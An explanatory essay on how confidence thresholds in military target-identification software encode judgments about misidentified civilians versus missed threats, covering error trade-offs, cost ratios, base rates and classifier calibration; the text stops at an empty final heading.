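# Confidence thresholds in military target identification and the value judgments they contain

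## What a confidence threshold does in target identification

Armed forces use software to help find and identify targets. The software takes data from cameras, radars and other sensors, or from intelligence databases, and sorts what it finds into categories such as "military vehicle" or "not a target". A program that does this sorting is a classifier. It usually attaches a number to each answer, the confidence score, which in most systems runs from 0 to 1. The score settles nothing by itself. Somebody has to decide how high it must be before the system treats an object or a person as a target, and that cut-off is the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, a vehicle that scores 0.93 counts as a target and a vehicle that scores 0.88 does not. (A score of 0.93 looks like a 93% chance of being right, but it is a true probability only if the classifier's scores match how often it is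 right, and many classifiers fail that test.)

Such thresholds matter in two kinds of military system. The first is the autonomous weapon system, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), defines as a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person activates it. The weapon compares sensor readings with a target profile, a stored description of a kind of target, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. The definition doesn't require AI, and it includes landmines and the automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and a person supervises almost all of them. The ICRC also sees those limits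 loosening, which makes mistaking a civilian for a target a more pressing problem.

The other kind is the decision-support system, which gives information to people who then decide. It applies no force itself. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, note that such software can filter and flag information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend an action.

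### From sensor image to target

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) reviews target recognition in synthetic aperture radar, which builds up a picture of the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite. The review divides recognition into two stages. Detection picks out the small regions of a large image that may contain a target, and classification then assigns each region to a category. Suppose that in an image of farmland, the detector marks a long metal object beside a barn, and the classifier labels it "mobile rocket launcher" with a score of 0.91. Because the score is above the threshold of 0.90, the software labels the object "target", though it could be a lorry of about the same size. If the detector had missed the object, the classifier would never have scored it, and changing the classifier's threshold would have made no difference.

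What happens next depends on the system. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a configuration based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition with an electro-optical sensor. Before launch, people approve the classes of object that the weapon may attack, build the target profiles and set the level of certainty that a match must reach. After launch, the weapon searches its area, classifies what it detects, ranks the qualifying objects, tracks the one it has chosen and confirms the match before it strikes. The people who set the threshold had therefore decided whether 0.91 was enough before the lorry came into view, and nobody reviews the score before the strike. Sari presents this configuration as an ideal type; in the standard use described by the manufacturer, the pilot assigns a particular target to each weapon.

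Sari's other example, the Harpy, has an easier task. It circles over a set area, detects radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and dives on a match, but breaks off if the radar stops emitting. The emission it detects is what defines the target category. A camera-guided weapon has to rely on learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, and a lorry can share many of those visual features with a launcher.

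In a decision-support system the same 0.91 puts a mark on an analyst's screen. Project Maven, a United States programme, works this way: it runs computer vision over video and satellite imagery and produces annotations for human analysts. Under NATO's procedure for planned attacks, as Sari sets it out, several steps then separate the mark from a strike. Staff build up a file on the target, check the intelligence behind it and review whether an attack would be lawful, and a commander approves it. Just before the attack, the unit carrying it out must obtain positive identification, meaning confirmation that the particular object in front of it is the valid target. Against a target that appears at short notice, the same steps shrink into a much shorter time. (How sure the law requires an attacker to be is a separate matter from what the software flags.)

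Blanchard and Bruun point out that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to lethal force, whereas one by a decision-support system does harm only if people act on it. They also warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, can turn the reviewer into a passive approver. Even a careful reviewer is limited by what the software flags. An analyst can reject a flagged lorry, but a real launcher that scores 0.85, below the threshold, produces no mark, and the analyst will find it only by searching the imagery independently. A low enough threshold would flag the launcher along with many more lorries, leaving less time to check each one.

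The two kinds of system are not always easy to distinguish. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it receives input from a decision-support system, as long as a human makes the decision. But that decision may be only a quick confirmation. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) discusses an intermediate case, "last mile targeting", where AI may assist a weapon that has only limited autonomy or has lost its connection to its operator.

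### Four outcomes

Each object the system examines either is a real target or is not, and the system either flags it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. The counts below are from an invented example in which a system with a threshold of 0.90 examines 10,000 vehicles, 200 of which are real targets.

| | Real target | Not a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 true positives | 98 false positives | 258 |
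| Not flagged | 40 false negatives | 9,702 true negatives | 9,742 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a person or object that the system treats as a target and that is not one. A false negative is a real target that the system fails to flag, or in plainer words a missed threat. Several rates come from the same table:

- The base rate is the share of real targets among everything examined: 200 of 10,000, or 2%.
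- The false positive rate is the share of all non-targets that the system flags: 98 of 9,800, or 1%.
- The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of real targets that the system flags: 160 of 200, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are targets: 160 of 258, or about 62%.

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, and confusing them is dangerous. This system wrongly flags only one non-target in a hundred, but 38% of the vehicles it flags are not targets, because non-targets outnumber targets by 49 to 1. If only 20 of the 10,000 vehicles were targets and the two error rates stayed the same, the system would flag 16 of those 20 and about 100 other vehicles, and precision would fall to about 14%. A manufacturer who quotes only a false positive rate therefore hasn't told a commander how often the system's flags will be wrong. Rates measured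 on a test range also may not hold in the field. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) cautions that performance figures are statistics over many cases and that they differ between settings.

A false positive may be a civilian, a civilian object such as a house or an ambulance, a friendly soldier, or an enemy fighter who has surrendered. In an August working paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) says that weapons aimed at people also put the wounded and the sick at risk. The discussion below deals mainly with misidentified civilians.

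A false positive can occur even when a classifier recognises a figure correctly. For example, it may identify a soldier in enemy uniform who has just thrown down his rifle to surrender. Attacking him would be unlawful, but if the people who prepared the test data labelled every figure in enemy uniform "soldier", the test would count the identification as correct.

Soldiers and airmen make these errors too. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) reports on an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians came to harm. In some cases the attackers had judged that the military value justified the harm to civilians. The vast majority resulted from human error, in which people either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants. The paper also describes attacks on hospitals by forces that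 wrongly believed they were hitting a military target, including the American strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015. One cause of such mistakes is that a red cross or crescent may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor. Software that received the same infrared image would have the same difficulty, whatever its threshold.

A confidence threshold affects whether the system mistakes a civilian for a combatant, but it does not protect a civilian standing next to a correctly identified rocket launcher. Whether an attacker may accept that person's death is a question of proportionality in the law of armed conflict, and that question would arise even if identification were perfect.

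### Why one error trades against the other

Changing the threshold doesn't change the scores the classifier has given the 10,000 vehicles. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.70 keeps every vehicle already flagged and adds those that scored at least 0.70 but below 0.90. Any real targets among the added vehicles are no longer missed, but any non-targets become false positives. Lowering the threshold can therefore never increase the number of missed threats or reduce the number of false positives, and raising it can never reduce missed threats or increase false positives. A threshold could eliminate both errors only if every real target scored higher than every non-target. In practice the scores overlap, because some lorries look enough like launchers to score higher than some real launchers.

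Continuing the invented example:

| Threshold | Real targets flagged | Missed threats | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 160 | 40 | 98 | 62% |
| 0.70 | 190 | 10 | 490 | 28% |

As the threshold falls, the number of false positives added per extra target rises. Lowering it from 0.97 to 0.90 finds 60 more targets and adds 88 false positives, about one and a half per extra target. Lowering it further to 0.70 finds only 30 more targets and adds about 13 false positives for each.

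Engineers draw this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Each threshold gives one point. A threshold so high that the system flags nothing sits in the bottom left corner, with no false positives and no targets found, and one so low that it flags everything sits in the top right. The curve between them shows every pair of rates the classifier can reach by moving its threshold, and the point for the threshold in use is called the operating point. Pure guessing would give a straight diagonal line between the two corners. A useful classifier's curve bows above that line towards the top left corner, which represents finding every target and flagging nothing else. Precision also depends on the base rate, which the curve does not show, so two regions can share an operating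 point and differ widely in precision.

*Combining gravitational wave search pipelines to find subthreshold signals in GWTC-5.0* (2026), an astronomy paper that also deals with separating signal from noise, finds that a threshold set high enough to exclude every false positive is highly unstable, because a single misclassified event can move it a long way. The same would hold for vehicles, though such a threshold may seem the humane choice. One lorry that scored 0.98 in the test data would push the threshold above 0.98. The system would then miss most of the real targets, and it could still misidentify a lorry that scores 0.99 next month.

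A better classifier allows fewer errors of both kinds, because its curve lies closer to the top left corner. More and better training data or a sharper sensor can improve a classifier. A second look from another angle may have a similar effect, but a unit under fire may not have time for one. In the example, an improved classifier might find 160 targets with 20 false positives, where the old one had 98. At a different threshold it might find 184 targets with the same 98 false positives, and there are many settings in between. The improvement does not determine which setting to use. With identical software, one force may use the whole gain to misidentify fewer civilians, and another to miss fewer threats. Horvitz and colleagues add that the decision about how much to spend on better data and modelling also affects the error rates.

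The curve shows which pairs of error rates are available, but not which pair is best. Finding the best threshold also requires stating how bad each error is compared with the other. That leaves three questions. Does the choice of a threshold express a technical preference, or a judgment about how many missed threats are as bad as one misidentified civilian? Who makes that choice in practice, and who should? And how much should the choice vary between, say, an empty stretch of sea and a crowded city?

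## How error costs and base rates determine a threshold

Before a threshold can be calculated, someone must decide how bad misidentifying a civilian is compared with missing a threat, because the calculation can't supply that judgment. For each object, the method compares the expected cost of treating it as a target with that of leaving it alone, and chooses the option with the lower expected cost. The expected cost of an error is its cost multiplied by its probability. Costs needn't be money. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the severity of an illness as an example, and in targeting the costs are mostly deaths and injuries.

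### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability that an object is a real target, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. A system that flags the object is wrong with probability 1 − p, so flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. A system that leaves it alone is wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

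(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose a vehicle has an 80% chance of being a rocket launcher, and a commander considers misidentifying one civilian as bad as missing nine threats. If a missed threat counts as one unit of harm, flagging the vehicle has an expected harm of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and leaving it alone has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The system should leave the vehicle alone, even though it is probably a launcher. The two expected harms are equal at a probability of 90%, and above that flagging does less expected harm. The rule can also favour acting on something unlikely. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate, because it would lose much more from fraud than from annoying a customer.

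The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If k is the ratio C_FP / C_FN, the threshold is k / (k + 1). A commander therefore has to compare one kind of death with another, but doesn't have to put an absolute figure on either.

### Reading a threshold backwards

The same formula turns any threshold t into the cost ratio that would justify it: k = t / (1 − t).

| Threshold on a true probability | Missed threats counted as equal to one misidentified civilian |
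|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

Small changes in the threshold correspond to large changes in the ratio when the threshold is close to 1. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.59 increases the ratio from 1 to about 1.4, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the ratio from 9 to 99.

Legal scholars use this conversion for criminal trials. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, jurors should convict only when the probability of guilt is at least 10/11, or about 91%. *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification* (Cullerne Bown, 2018) traces this approach to a 1968 article by John Kaplan.

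A threshold can imply a cost ratio that nobody chose. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms maximize accuracy, which in effect sets a probability threshold of 0.5. A developer who leaves that default in a targeting system has built in a cost ratio of 1, which treats misidentifying a civilian and missing a threat as equally bad, perhaps without having considered either error. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, call inferring values from a threshold "reverse engineering". In their sense, the values implicit in a threshold are those that would support it if somebody accepted them, which need not be the values that motivated the person who set it. That person may have been following a convention. A threshold of 0.5 on a true probability is therefore evidence about what a system does, but only weak evidence about what its developers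 believe.

### What the rule assumes

The simple formula assigns correct outcomes a cost of zero. The general version, given by Elkan and by Kaivanto and Steel, subtracts the cost of the correct outcome from the cost of each error. It then divides the result for attacking a non-target by the result for missing a threat. Suppose a missed launcher costs 10 units, a correct attack on it costs 2 (the munition and the danger to the crew), and an attack on a misidentified civilian costs 72. The simple formula gives a ratio of 72 / 10 = 7.2 and a threshold of 0.88. The general one gives (72 − 0) / (10 − 2) = 9 and a threshold of 0.90.

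Counting the value of correct outcomes can change the cost ratio considerably. Kaivanto and Steel observe that where a disease has no effective treatment, a patient may lose little from a missed diagnosis. A unit that couldn't reach a launcher before it fired would likewise lose little by failing to flag it, so the unit's cost ratio should be higher, however dangerous the launcher is. Cullerne Bown reports that Kaplan thought leaving out the value of correct outcomes made no difference of substance. That holds if correct outcomes have no value, or if each is exactly as good as the corresponding error is bad, but neither condition is obviously true of an attack.

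Costs must also be measured from a single baseline. Elkan shows how easy this is to get wrong, using a well-known German loan dataset. The published costs were 0 for refusing a customer who would have defaulted and 1 for refusing one who would have repaid, although the bank's cash flow from a refusal is the same in both cases. A military planner could make a similar mistake by counting the lives a launcher's rockets would have taken as a benefit of destroying it and again as a cost of missing it. If the right ratio was 9, this double counting would halve it to 4.5 and lower the threshold from 0.90 to 0.82.

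Two more assumptions are that errors simply add up, so that the tenth misidentified civilian is exactly as bad as the first, and that every error of a given kind costs the same. A commander who believes that a second mistake in the same town would do more damage than the first rejects the first assumption. The second does not always hold either. Elkan notes that the cost of approving a fraudulent payment depends on its size. Similarly, missing a loaded launcher is worse than missing an empty one, and if the system can tell them apart, the rule gives them different thresholds.

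### From probabilities to raw scores

Many classifiers produce a raw score, a number on no particular scale that tends to be higher for targets. To apply the rule to such a score, an engineer needs to know how strongly it points to a target. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how often real targets produce that score divided by how often non-targets do. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, stresses that neither frequency is informative without the other. Evidence that appears in 1 of 100 guilty cases and 1 of 1,000 innocent ones has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it points towards guilt though it is rare among the guilty. Evidence that appears in 1 of 5 guilty cases and 4 of 5 innocent ones has a ratio of 0.25 and points towards innocence. Kaplow adds that engineers first developed the formal theory of such decisions, signal detection theory,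 for radar.

Bayes' theorem connects the likelihood ratio to the probability p. In terms of odds (the probability of a target divided by the probability of a non-target), it is a single multiplication:

odds after seeing the score = likelihood ratio × odds before seeing it.

The odds before seeing the score come from the base rate. With 200 threats among 10,000 people they are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. Since the expected-cost rule requires the odds after seeing the score to be at least k, the rule for a raw score is

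likelihood ratio ≥ k × odds against a target,

where the odds against a target are 49 in this case. The base rate appears in this version and not in the earlier one because p already contains it. A probability of 0.9 means the same thing in a crowded market and on a front line, but the raw score that justifies such a probability is different in each place.

By the same reasoning, a probability computed for one population is wrong for another with a different base rate. Elkan proves a formula for converting it, provided that targets and non-targets each look the same in both populations. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of launchers and lorries, and it correctly gives a vehicle a 90% probability of being a launcher, or odds of 9 to 1. In a region with 49 lorries for every launcher, the odds fall to 9 to 49 and the probability to about 16%.

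### A worked example

A hypothetical system gives each person it observes a raw score. Scores are normally distributed with mean 0 for civilians and mean 3 for threats, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the two bell curves overlap. At a score of x, the heights of the curves are proportional to exp(−(x − 3)²/2) for threats and exp(−x²/2) for civilians. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, exp(3x − 4.5).

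The cut-off is the score at which this equals k times the odds against a threat. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives

cut-off = 1.5 + (ln k + ln(odds against)) / 3,

which is a special case of a formula that Kaivanto and Steel give. With 200 threats among 10,000 people, the odds against are 49, and ln 49 is 3.892.

- For a cost ratio of 1, ln k is 0 and the cut-off is 1.5 + 3.892/3 = 2.80. About 58.0% of threats and 0.258% of civilians score above it.
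- For a cost ratio of 9, ln k is 2.197 and the cut-off is 1.5 + 6.089/3 = 3.53. About 29.8% of threats and 0.0208% of civilians score above it.
- With 5,000 threats and 5,000 civilians, the odds against are 1 and their logarithm is 0. For a cost ratio of 9 the cut-off is 1.5 + 2.197/3 = 2.23, and about 77.9% of threats and 1.28% of civilians score above it.

| Threats among 10,000 people | Cost ratio | Cut-off | Threats found | Threats missed | Civilians flagged |
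|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 2.80 | 116 | 84 | 25 |
| 200 | 9 | 3.53 | 60 | 140 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 9 | 2.23 | 3,893 | 1,107 | 64 |

Each cut-off has the lower total cost at its own ratio. In the first population, if a misidentified civilian counts as nine missed threats, the total cost is about 159 at the cut-off of 3.53 (about 140 missed threats plus nine times about 2 misidentified civilians) and about 311 at the cut-off of 2.80. If the two errors count equally, the totals are about 142 and 109, so the lower cut-off is better.

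The second and third rows use the same values and differ only in the mixture of people. Someone who scores 2.5 has a 29% chance of being a threat in the population with 200 threats and a 95% chance in the other. If a force applied the other population's cut-off of 2.23 to the population with 200 threats, the system would find about 156 of them and flag about 125 civilians. At a cost ratio of 9, the missed threats and flagged civilians would total about 1,170 units, nearly six times the 200 units that would result from switching the system off and missing every threat.

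The cost ratio also differs from the resulting ratio of errors, although people often confuse the two. At a cost ratio of 9, the system misses about 69 threats for each civilian it flags in the first population, and about 17 in the second. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) makes the same point about juries, arguing that convicting at 91% certainty can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, depending on how well juries tell guilt from innocence and how many defendants are guilty. It can even produce more wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals. Cullerne Bown accepts the argument and considers it unrefuted.

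DeKay's extreme case has an uncomfortable parallel in targeting. In a group of 9,900 threats and 100 civilians, a weaker classifier, with the two averages only 1 apart instead of 3, would flag 97 of the civilians and miss 19 threats at a cost ratio of 9. Everyone in the group starts with a 99% chance of being a threat, and the weak classifier seldom provides enough evidence to lower a civilian's probability below the 90% threshold. The rule minimises the total cost but does not limit the risk to any individual civilian.

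### Capping one error rate instead

The Neyman–Pearson rule, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, sets a firmer limit on the rate of one kind of error, usually the more serious one, and then makes the other error rate as low as possible within that limit. For example, a force might decide that the system may flag at most one civilian in a thousand, and choose the lowest cut-off that meets this limit.

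The rule appeals to people who cannot or will not put numbers on costs. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the example of disease screening, where some consequences of a wrong diagnosis, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to measure precisely. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, go further and write that assigning the costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral". An official who caps the rate of misidentified civilians does not have to write down how many missed threats one civilian is worth.

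The cap still implies a cost ratio. Feng and colleagues note that the Neyman–Pearson rule also comes down to a cut-off on the probability p, and every such cut-off corresponds to a cost ratio. *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification* (Li, Tong and Li, 2020) describes the correspondence as one to one when the true error rates are known. In the worked example, the implied ratio is the likelihood ratio at the cut-off divided by the odds against a threat.

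| Cap on share of civilians flagged | Cut-off | Threats found, of 200 | Civilians flagged, of 9,800 | Implied cost ratio with 200 threats | Implied cost ratio with 5,000 threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 150 | 98 | 0.24 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 93 | 10 | 2.4 | 118 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 47 | 1 | 16 | 778 |

A cap of 1% may look strict, but in the population with 200 threats it treats a missed threat as about four times as bad as a misidentified civilian. In the population with 5,000 threats, the same cap treats a misidentified civilian as twelve times as bad as a missed threat. An official who announces a fixed cap as an expression of fixed values is therefore mistaken if the system will operate in both places. (An official who thinks each civilian is entitled to a low risk of misidentification, whatever the total cost, could reply that the cap expresses exactly that, and that the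 implied ratio is a by-product.)

The implied cost ratio also depends on which error the cap applies to. A ship's crew might insist on missing no more than 5% of threats. In the example with 200 threats, that requires a cut-off of 1.36, which flags about 859 civilians and implies that one missed threat is as bad as 76 misidentified civilians. Horvitz and colleagues advise government agencies to document the false positive and false negative thresholds they find acceptable. Working out the implied cost ratio from such a document would also require the base rate and the score distributions.

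A classifier that meets an error cap in tests may still exceed it afterwards. Li and colleagues simulated the common practice of adjusting the costs until a classifier's error rate on test data falls below the cap, which they set at 10%. They tried four kinds of classifier on three kinds of data and ran each combination 200 times. The classifiers almost always met the cap on the test data, but their true error rate exceeded it in 0% to 82.5% of runs, depending on the combination.

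A more cautious method sets aside a sample of civilians' scores and places the cut-off high enough in that sample to make a breach of the cap unlikely. By the formula that Li and colleagues quote, a developer who wants to be 95% sure of flagging no more than one civilian in a thousand needs the scores of at least 2,995 civilians, and with only that many must set the cut-off at the highest score. For one in ten thousand, the minimum is 29,956. Even then some risk remains. *Tightening Control* states that no classifier that approaches the ideal one as data accumulate can be guaranteed to stay within the cap when trained on a finite amount of data.

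### Why values alone do not fix a threshold

Philosophers of science have long argued that how much evidence someone needs before accepting a claim should depend on how serious a mistake would be. Kaivanto and Steel agree, but object that the literature has mostly left out base rates. Their main example is a test for tuberculosis. They take the judgment that missing a case is 400 times as bad as a false alarm from a 1971 medical study, and hold that ratio fixed while they vary how common the disease is.

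| Place | People with tuberculosis | Best share of healthy people to flag | Share of cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.05% | about 2% | about 14% |
| Romania | 0.12% | about 10% | about 40% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 0.87% | 78% | 96% |

Someone who knew the values but not the prevalence could not say whether the test should flag 2% of healthy people or 78%. The example is simplified, since the costs in Zambia surely differ from those in the United States, and Kaivanto and Steel say they hold the cost ratio constant to keep the cases comparable. But the argument works as long as the ratio could be the same in two places with different prevalence, because the cut-offs would still have to differ.

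They draw a further conclusion about groups within a population. Tuberculosis is up to 17 times as common in United States prisons as in the country at large. If doctors use the general cut-off for prisoners, they miss cases that a cut-off suited to prisoners would find, and Kaivanto and Steel write that this can amount to placing a lower value on prisoners' lives. In targeting, the harm runs the other way, because the people a force flags are the ones at risk. A force that tunes a cut-off where fighters are numerous and then uses it where they are rare gives less weight to the civilians of the second place. With the cut-off of 2.23 in the worked example, the implied cost ratio drops from 9 to 0.18. (How far a force should adjust its thresholds as conditions change also depends on how well it can know the base rate.)

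Kaivanto and Steel also claim that base rates have much the stronger influence, and that changes in costs become inconsequential when a base rate is close to zero. In the worked example, though, moving from a ratio of 1 to a ratio of 9 raises the cut-off by 0.73 at every base rate, but has less effect on the number of errors as the base rate approaches zero. With only 2 threats among 10,000 people, the system flags on average one person in every four such groups at a ratio of 1, and hardly anyone at a ratio of 9.

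Base rates explain another of their results, that a better classifier can make more errors of one kind. If the two averages in the worked example were only 1 apart, with 200 threats and a cost ratio of 1, the best cut-off would be so high that the system would flag almost nobody. With the averages 3 apart, it would flag 116 threats and 25 civilians. The better classifier lowers the total cost but misidentifies more civilians, because the weaker classifier's scores almost never justified flagging anyone. The number of misidentified civilians falls again only with further improvement, to about 5 when the averages are 5 apart.

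Test results at a single threshold are therefore a poor guide for a buyer whose error costs and base rates differ from the tester's. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should judge classifiers across a range of thresholds and base rates. They reviewed papers from leading machine-learning conferences and found that most evaluated classifiers at a fixed threshold or on the few highest-ranked cases.

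Error counts from the population where a system will operate show what cost ratio a threshold implies better than the threshold itself does. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, lowering the threshold from 0.97 to 0.90 adds 88 false positives and finds 60 more targets, which is worthwhile only if the cost ratio is below 60/88, or 0.68. Lowering it further to 0.70 would add 392 false positives and find 30 more targets, so stopping at 0.90 makes sense only if the ratio is above 30/392, or 0.08. If the scores were true probabilities, a threshold of 0.90 would imply that a false positive is nine times as bad as a missed threat. The counts instead imply that a missed threat is worse, because only 60 of the 148 vehicles that scored between 0.90 and 0.97, or 41%, were targets.

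## When a confidence score is not a probability

A threshold of 0.90 corresponds to a cost ratio of 9 only if about nine in ten of the vehicles that score 0.90 are targets. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies in this way, and a developer can check this only by comparing the scores with what the vehicles turned out to be.

### How engineers measure calibration

An engineer runs the classifier on labelled images, groups the results by score, and compares the average score in each group with the share of real targets in it. The table shows invented results for 1,000 vehicles.

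| Score | Vehicles | Average score | Share that are real targets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 150 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 150 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of real targets against the average score. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. In this diagram, every point lies below the diagonal, so the classifier is overconfident, and the gap widens as the scores rise. Points above the diagonal would mean it was underconfident.

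The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each group. For this table it is about 0.10. That understates the error that matters for targeting, because half the vehicles have very low scores, where the gap is small, while the threshold will probably be near the top, where the gap is 0.30. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the ECE has this drawback for object detectors, because so many of their detections score close to zero. The ECE also excludes objects the detector misses, because they have no score.

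Suppose a commander who counts one misidentified civilian as equal to nine missed threats sets the threshold at 0.90, but only 60% of the vehicles scoring 0.90 are real targets. The odds at the threshold are then 60 to 40, so the commander has in effect accepted one misidentified civilian per 1.5 missed threats avoided, instead of the intended nine. Among 100 such vehicles, the commander expects 10 mistakes and gets 40. If all 40 are civilian vehicles, flagging the group does 40 × 9 = 360 units of harm by the commander's own weighting, while leaving it alone does 60. Underconfident scores have the opposite effect. If 97% of the vehicles scoring 0.90 were real targets, the same threshold would in effect equate one misidentified civilian with about 32 missed threats, and the force would miss threats that its commander meant it to catch.

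A classifier can be well calibrated and still be useless. If 2% of the vehicles in a region are launchers, a classifier that gave every vehicle there a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell a launcher from a lorry. An overconfident classifier, on the other hand, may still rank vehicles well. Standard recalibration methods make its scores more accurate without reversing the order of any two vehicles. The ROC curve therefore stays essentially the same, but the score corresponding to each point on it changes.

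### Why neural networks tend to be overconfident

Training is part of the reason a neural network's scores can be too high. The usual method penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the score it gives to the correct answer. The penalty is 0.105 for a score of 0.90 and 0.010 for a score of 0.99, so training keeps pushing scores towards 1 even after the network labels every training image correctly. The network makes more mistakes on new images, but its scores remain extreme.

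Most classifiers end with a function called softmax, which converts the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, one for each category on the developer's list. If the list contains only "launcher" and "lorry", the two scores for a combine harvester must still add up to 1, and it may score 0.95 as a launcher.

Guo and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2017. They introduced the modern way of estimating expected calibration error (ECE) and concluded that deep networks are systematically overconfident, according to *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They also proposed a simple remedy, temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by a constant before the softmax step. With two categories, raw outputs that differ by 2.2 give a score of 0.90, and dividing them by 2 lowers the score to 0.75.

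Temperature scaling adjusts only one number. With two categories, it always leaves a score of 0.50 unchanged, so it couldn't correct the scores in the table above, where only 35% of the vehicles scoring about 0.50 are targets. Platt scaling can also shift all the scores up or down, and isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises.

### Recent measurements

Object detectors have to locate objects as well as label them, and researchers have studied their calibration less than that of classifiers. According to the same review of metrics, detectors built on deep networks are miscalibrated even on images like those in their training data.

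Zhang and colleagues tested person detectors on thermal images. A detector given the real temperature difference between each person and the surroundings had an expected calibration error of 0.142, compared with about 0.05 when they shuffled those differences between images or removed their absolute scale. Temperature scaling, a method for recalibrating confidence scores, removed most of the extra error that came from the scale, but not the part that came from matching each person with the right background. The real measurements also gave slightly better detection than an imitation computed from the greyscale picture. An input that helps a detector find people can therefore still make its scores less reliable.

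*Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) tested a detector on infrared drone images in which a person typically fills less than 0.1% of the picture. Training the detector with a standard method meant to improve calibration instead raised its calibration error, for example from 0.069 to 0.076 on the images where people stood out least from the background. The method counts a detection as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the true box by at least half. For a person 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a box that is off by 2 pixels sideways and 1 pixel vertically overlaps by only 0.30, so training lowered the scores of detections that were in the right place. A measure based on distance gave better results, though mainly when correctness was also judged by distance. The differences are small, but they show that a calibration figure depends on what the tester counts as correct.

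Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can give two kinds of confidence: the probability the network computes for the words of its answer, and the number it writes when a user asks how sure it is. Recent tests on everyday images, not military ones, have found serious faults in both. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average computed confidence of 0.999 on 2,000 questions but answered 55.6% of them correctly. Every answer scored at least 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have excluded none of the wrong ones. According to the paper, the extreme scores may partly result from computing confidence over very short answers.

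*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested how well a model's written confidence and its computed probability each separated right answers from wrong ones. It measured this by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Computed probability scored as high as 0.99, while written confidence scored at chance. The study covered only two small models, and it cites earlier work in which some language models' written confidence was better calibrated than their computed probability.

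Training a model to give better-calibrated confidence scores doesn't necessarily make those scores depend on what it sees. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of a model's written analysis of an image and checked whether its stated confidence in what it had seen changed. That confidence barely changed in about 64–73% of comparisons for the original model and about 70–79% after calibration training.

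### When conditions change

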